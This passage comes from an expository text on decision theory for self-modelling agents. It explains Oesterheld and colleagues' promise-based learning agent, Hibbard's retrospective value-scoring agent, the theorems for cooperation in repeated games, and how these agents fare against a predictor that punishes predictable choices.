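| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | Steady | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.4 | Bold | 0 |

Whenever Bold wins, it pays all its money and gets nothing back. It must then save more than 0.5 from ever smaller allowances before it can win again. Its next wins come in rounds 11, 19, 32 and 54, and it wins only 12 of the first 1,000 rounds. The agent's average reward over those rounds is 0.494. Steady pays 0.5 and receives 0.5 whenever it wins, so it never runs out of money. The agent never needs to test Modest, because Modest's promised reward is never higher than what the agent already expects.

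The agent predicts only one fact about itself, the reward it is about to get. It doesn't estimate what its program will do or what reward it would have received from the option it rejected, so the contradiction that the all-knowing agent faced can't arise.

The promises are needed to make the tests fair. Suppose an agent followed whichever policy had earned more in the past, and in each round it chose a number and received that number as its reward. If it tested "take the largest number" mostly in rounds where all the numbers were small, that policy would look worse than an inferior policy tested in rounds with larger numbers. Promises avoid this problem because they can be adjusted to the options in each round.

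### What the agent earns, and what it costs to run

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option gives a reward of at least $L$ whenever the agent takes it, and a quick calculation identifies the option and $L$, the agent's average reward is at least $L$ in the limit. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, taking one box always pays a million dollars, so the agent learns to take one box. A similar theorem covers rewards that are fixed but too hard to compute. Offered a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a very remote binary digit of π, the agent learns to take the 0.6 if it can't guess such digits better than chance.

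The first theorem also applies to the repeated copy game. If the other player is an exact copy that runs on the same inputs, the agent gets 3 whenever it cooperates. Its average payoff must therefore approach 3, which requires cooperating in almost every round. Two identical auctions test the same hypothesis in the same round, so their moves always match, unlike those of copies that explore independently.

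When the two players are different agents of this kind, many more outcomes are possible. A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their security levels, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the limit, no such agent gets less than its security level.

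The proof constructs the two agents to behave this way. Suppose that both expect 2.5 and cooperate in 95% of rounds, which earns them at least 2.85 on average. In the remaining rounds, one player tests a move while the other chooses the reply that gives the first player the lowest payoff. The agent tests the hypothesis "defect and expect 5" only in these rounds, where defecting earns 1. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 4, so the agent can justifiably reject it.

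Oesterheld and colleagues find the theorem compelling because some standard learning rules always end in mutual defection in this game. Their agents also care only about the current round, so concern for reputation can't explain the cooperation. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. The two players in the proof share their random choices and know when to punish. If both players defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, each averages 1.02. This is above the security level, so the theorem also allows outcomes very close to this one.

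The agent needs only slightly more computation time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent takes $g(t)$ multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes, whereas AIXItl's factor is $2^l$. Some extra time is unavoidable, though. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. So this agent, too, is missing from its own hypothesis class, but its guarantees don't require a grain of truth, only a hypothesis that promises a high reward and whose recommendations achieve it.

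These guarantees all hold only in the limit. Bold could have won the first hundred rounds if it had started with enough money, and an agent that faces a problem only once has no guarantee.

### Learning values from one's own past

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted an agent that could judge upgrades to its own computing power without having to simulate the result. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, has the agent look back instead of ahead. After $t$ turns, it gives each past action $a_i$ a score based on the rewards $u_j$ that followed:

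$$\text{score}(a_i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the denominator corrects for recent actions having had less time to produce rewards. With $\gamma=0.5$, an action followed by rewards of 0, 1 and 1 scores $0.75/0.875$, or about 0.86. A reward of 1 in every turn would score 2.

The agent then adds these scores to its history as if they were further observations. It looks for the single program that best explains the whole history, favouring shorter programs, and uses that program to predict the score of each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

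The scores reflect what the agent actually did afterwards. Unlike AIXI, this agent makes no assumption about its later self. In the trap that gave a reward of 5 and then forced a system to do nothing, it would record that reward followed by no more. The agent could learn to avoid the trap without knowing why it had stopped acting.

In an email, Hibbard (2015) discusses Benja Fallenstein's example of an agent whose average reward has risen after every hardware upgrade. A model far too small to simulate the agent could still predict that the next upgrade will help. Hibbard's own example is chess. Researchers have found a rough relation between how far ahead a chess program searches and how well it plays, and they can use this relation to predict a stronger program's rating before anyone builds it.

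All this is computable, because Hibbard allows only programs whose loops repeat a fixed number of times, so they always stop. But the computation needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate it. Hibbard also argues that in a universe that can hold only a finite amount of information, agents don't need Peano arithmetic and can avoid the problems connected with Löb's theorem. This is true in principle, but his limit of $10^{120}$ bits leaves far too many cases for any machine to check.

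Hibbard does not prove that the agent's predicted scores become accurate or that its choices become good, even in the limit. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, he expects that safety claims about such agents may have to rest on statistical confidence instead of proof. Old scores reflect how the agent behaved when it knew less, so it may undervalue an action that it would now follow with better choices. The formula also does not make the agent try actions it has never taken.

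### The three approaches on the adversarial offer

A logical inductor supplies beliefs, so a designer has to add a rule for choosing. Suppose the rule treats the prediction as already fixed, as causal expected utility does. In some round, let $q$ be the price of the sentence "I will play safe in this round". The agent then values the risky option at $q$. It plays safe, making the sentence true, exactly when $q$ is below 0.5.

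This is the paradoxical sentence again. Its price approaches 50 cents, and the share of rounds in which the agent plays safe repeatedly returns to about one half. At those times the agent's average reward is about 0.25, half of what a program with no beliefs would get by always playing safe, even though no efficient trader could improve the agent's probability for its own choice.

The designer could instead have the agent ask what it would get *given* each act. Given that it takes the risky option, it gets nothing, so it should play safe. But once it reliably plays safe, it is again conditioning on an act it almost never takes, and its estimate for that act may not make sense. Oesterheld and colleagues say that choosing by a logical inductor's expected utilities fails for this kind of reason, which Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. Random exploration would help, but they don't think a theory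 of rationality should require it.

Their own agent is the only one of the three with a guarantee here, which is that its average score will be at least 0.5 in the limit. Hibbard's agent should do equally well once it has tried both options, since the safe option adds 0.5 to the score and the risky one adds nothing. But if it starts with the risky option, no theorem guarantees that it will ever try the safe one.

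The answer changes if the predictor knows how likely the agent is to play safe but can't foresee each random choice. Let the agent play safe with probability $p$, and let the risky option pay 1 with the same probability. The agent then averages

$$\tfrac12p+(1-p)p=\tfrac32p-p^2$$

This is highest at $p=\tfrac34$, where it equals 0.5625. In an email, Hibbard proposes that an agent whom others can predict should learn when to choose at random, which here would earn more than always playing safe. Oesterheld and colleagues set conditions that don't require an agent to make the best use of randomness, and they defend this choice with a version of Newcomb's problem. In it, taking one box pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, where $p$ is now the probability of taking one box, and taking both pays $\tfrac p4$ more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75. An agent that randomises to minimise regret, the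 amount by which the other option would have paid more, ends up taking both boxes and gets 0.25.
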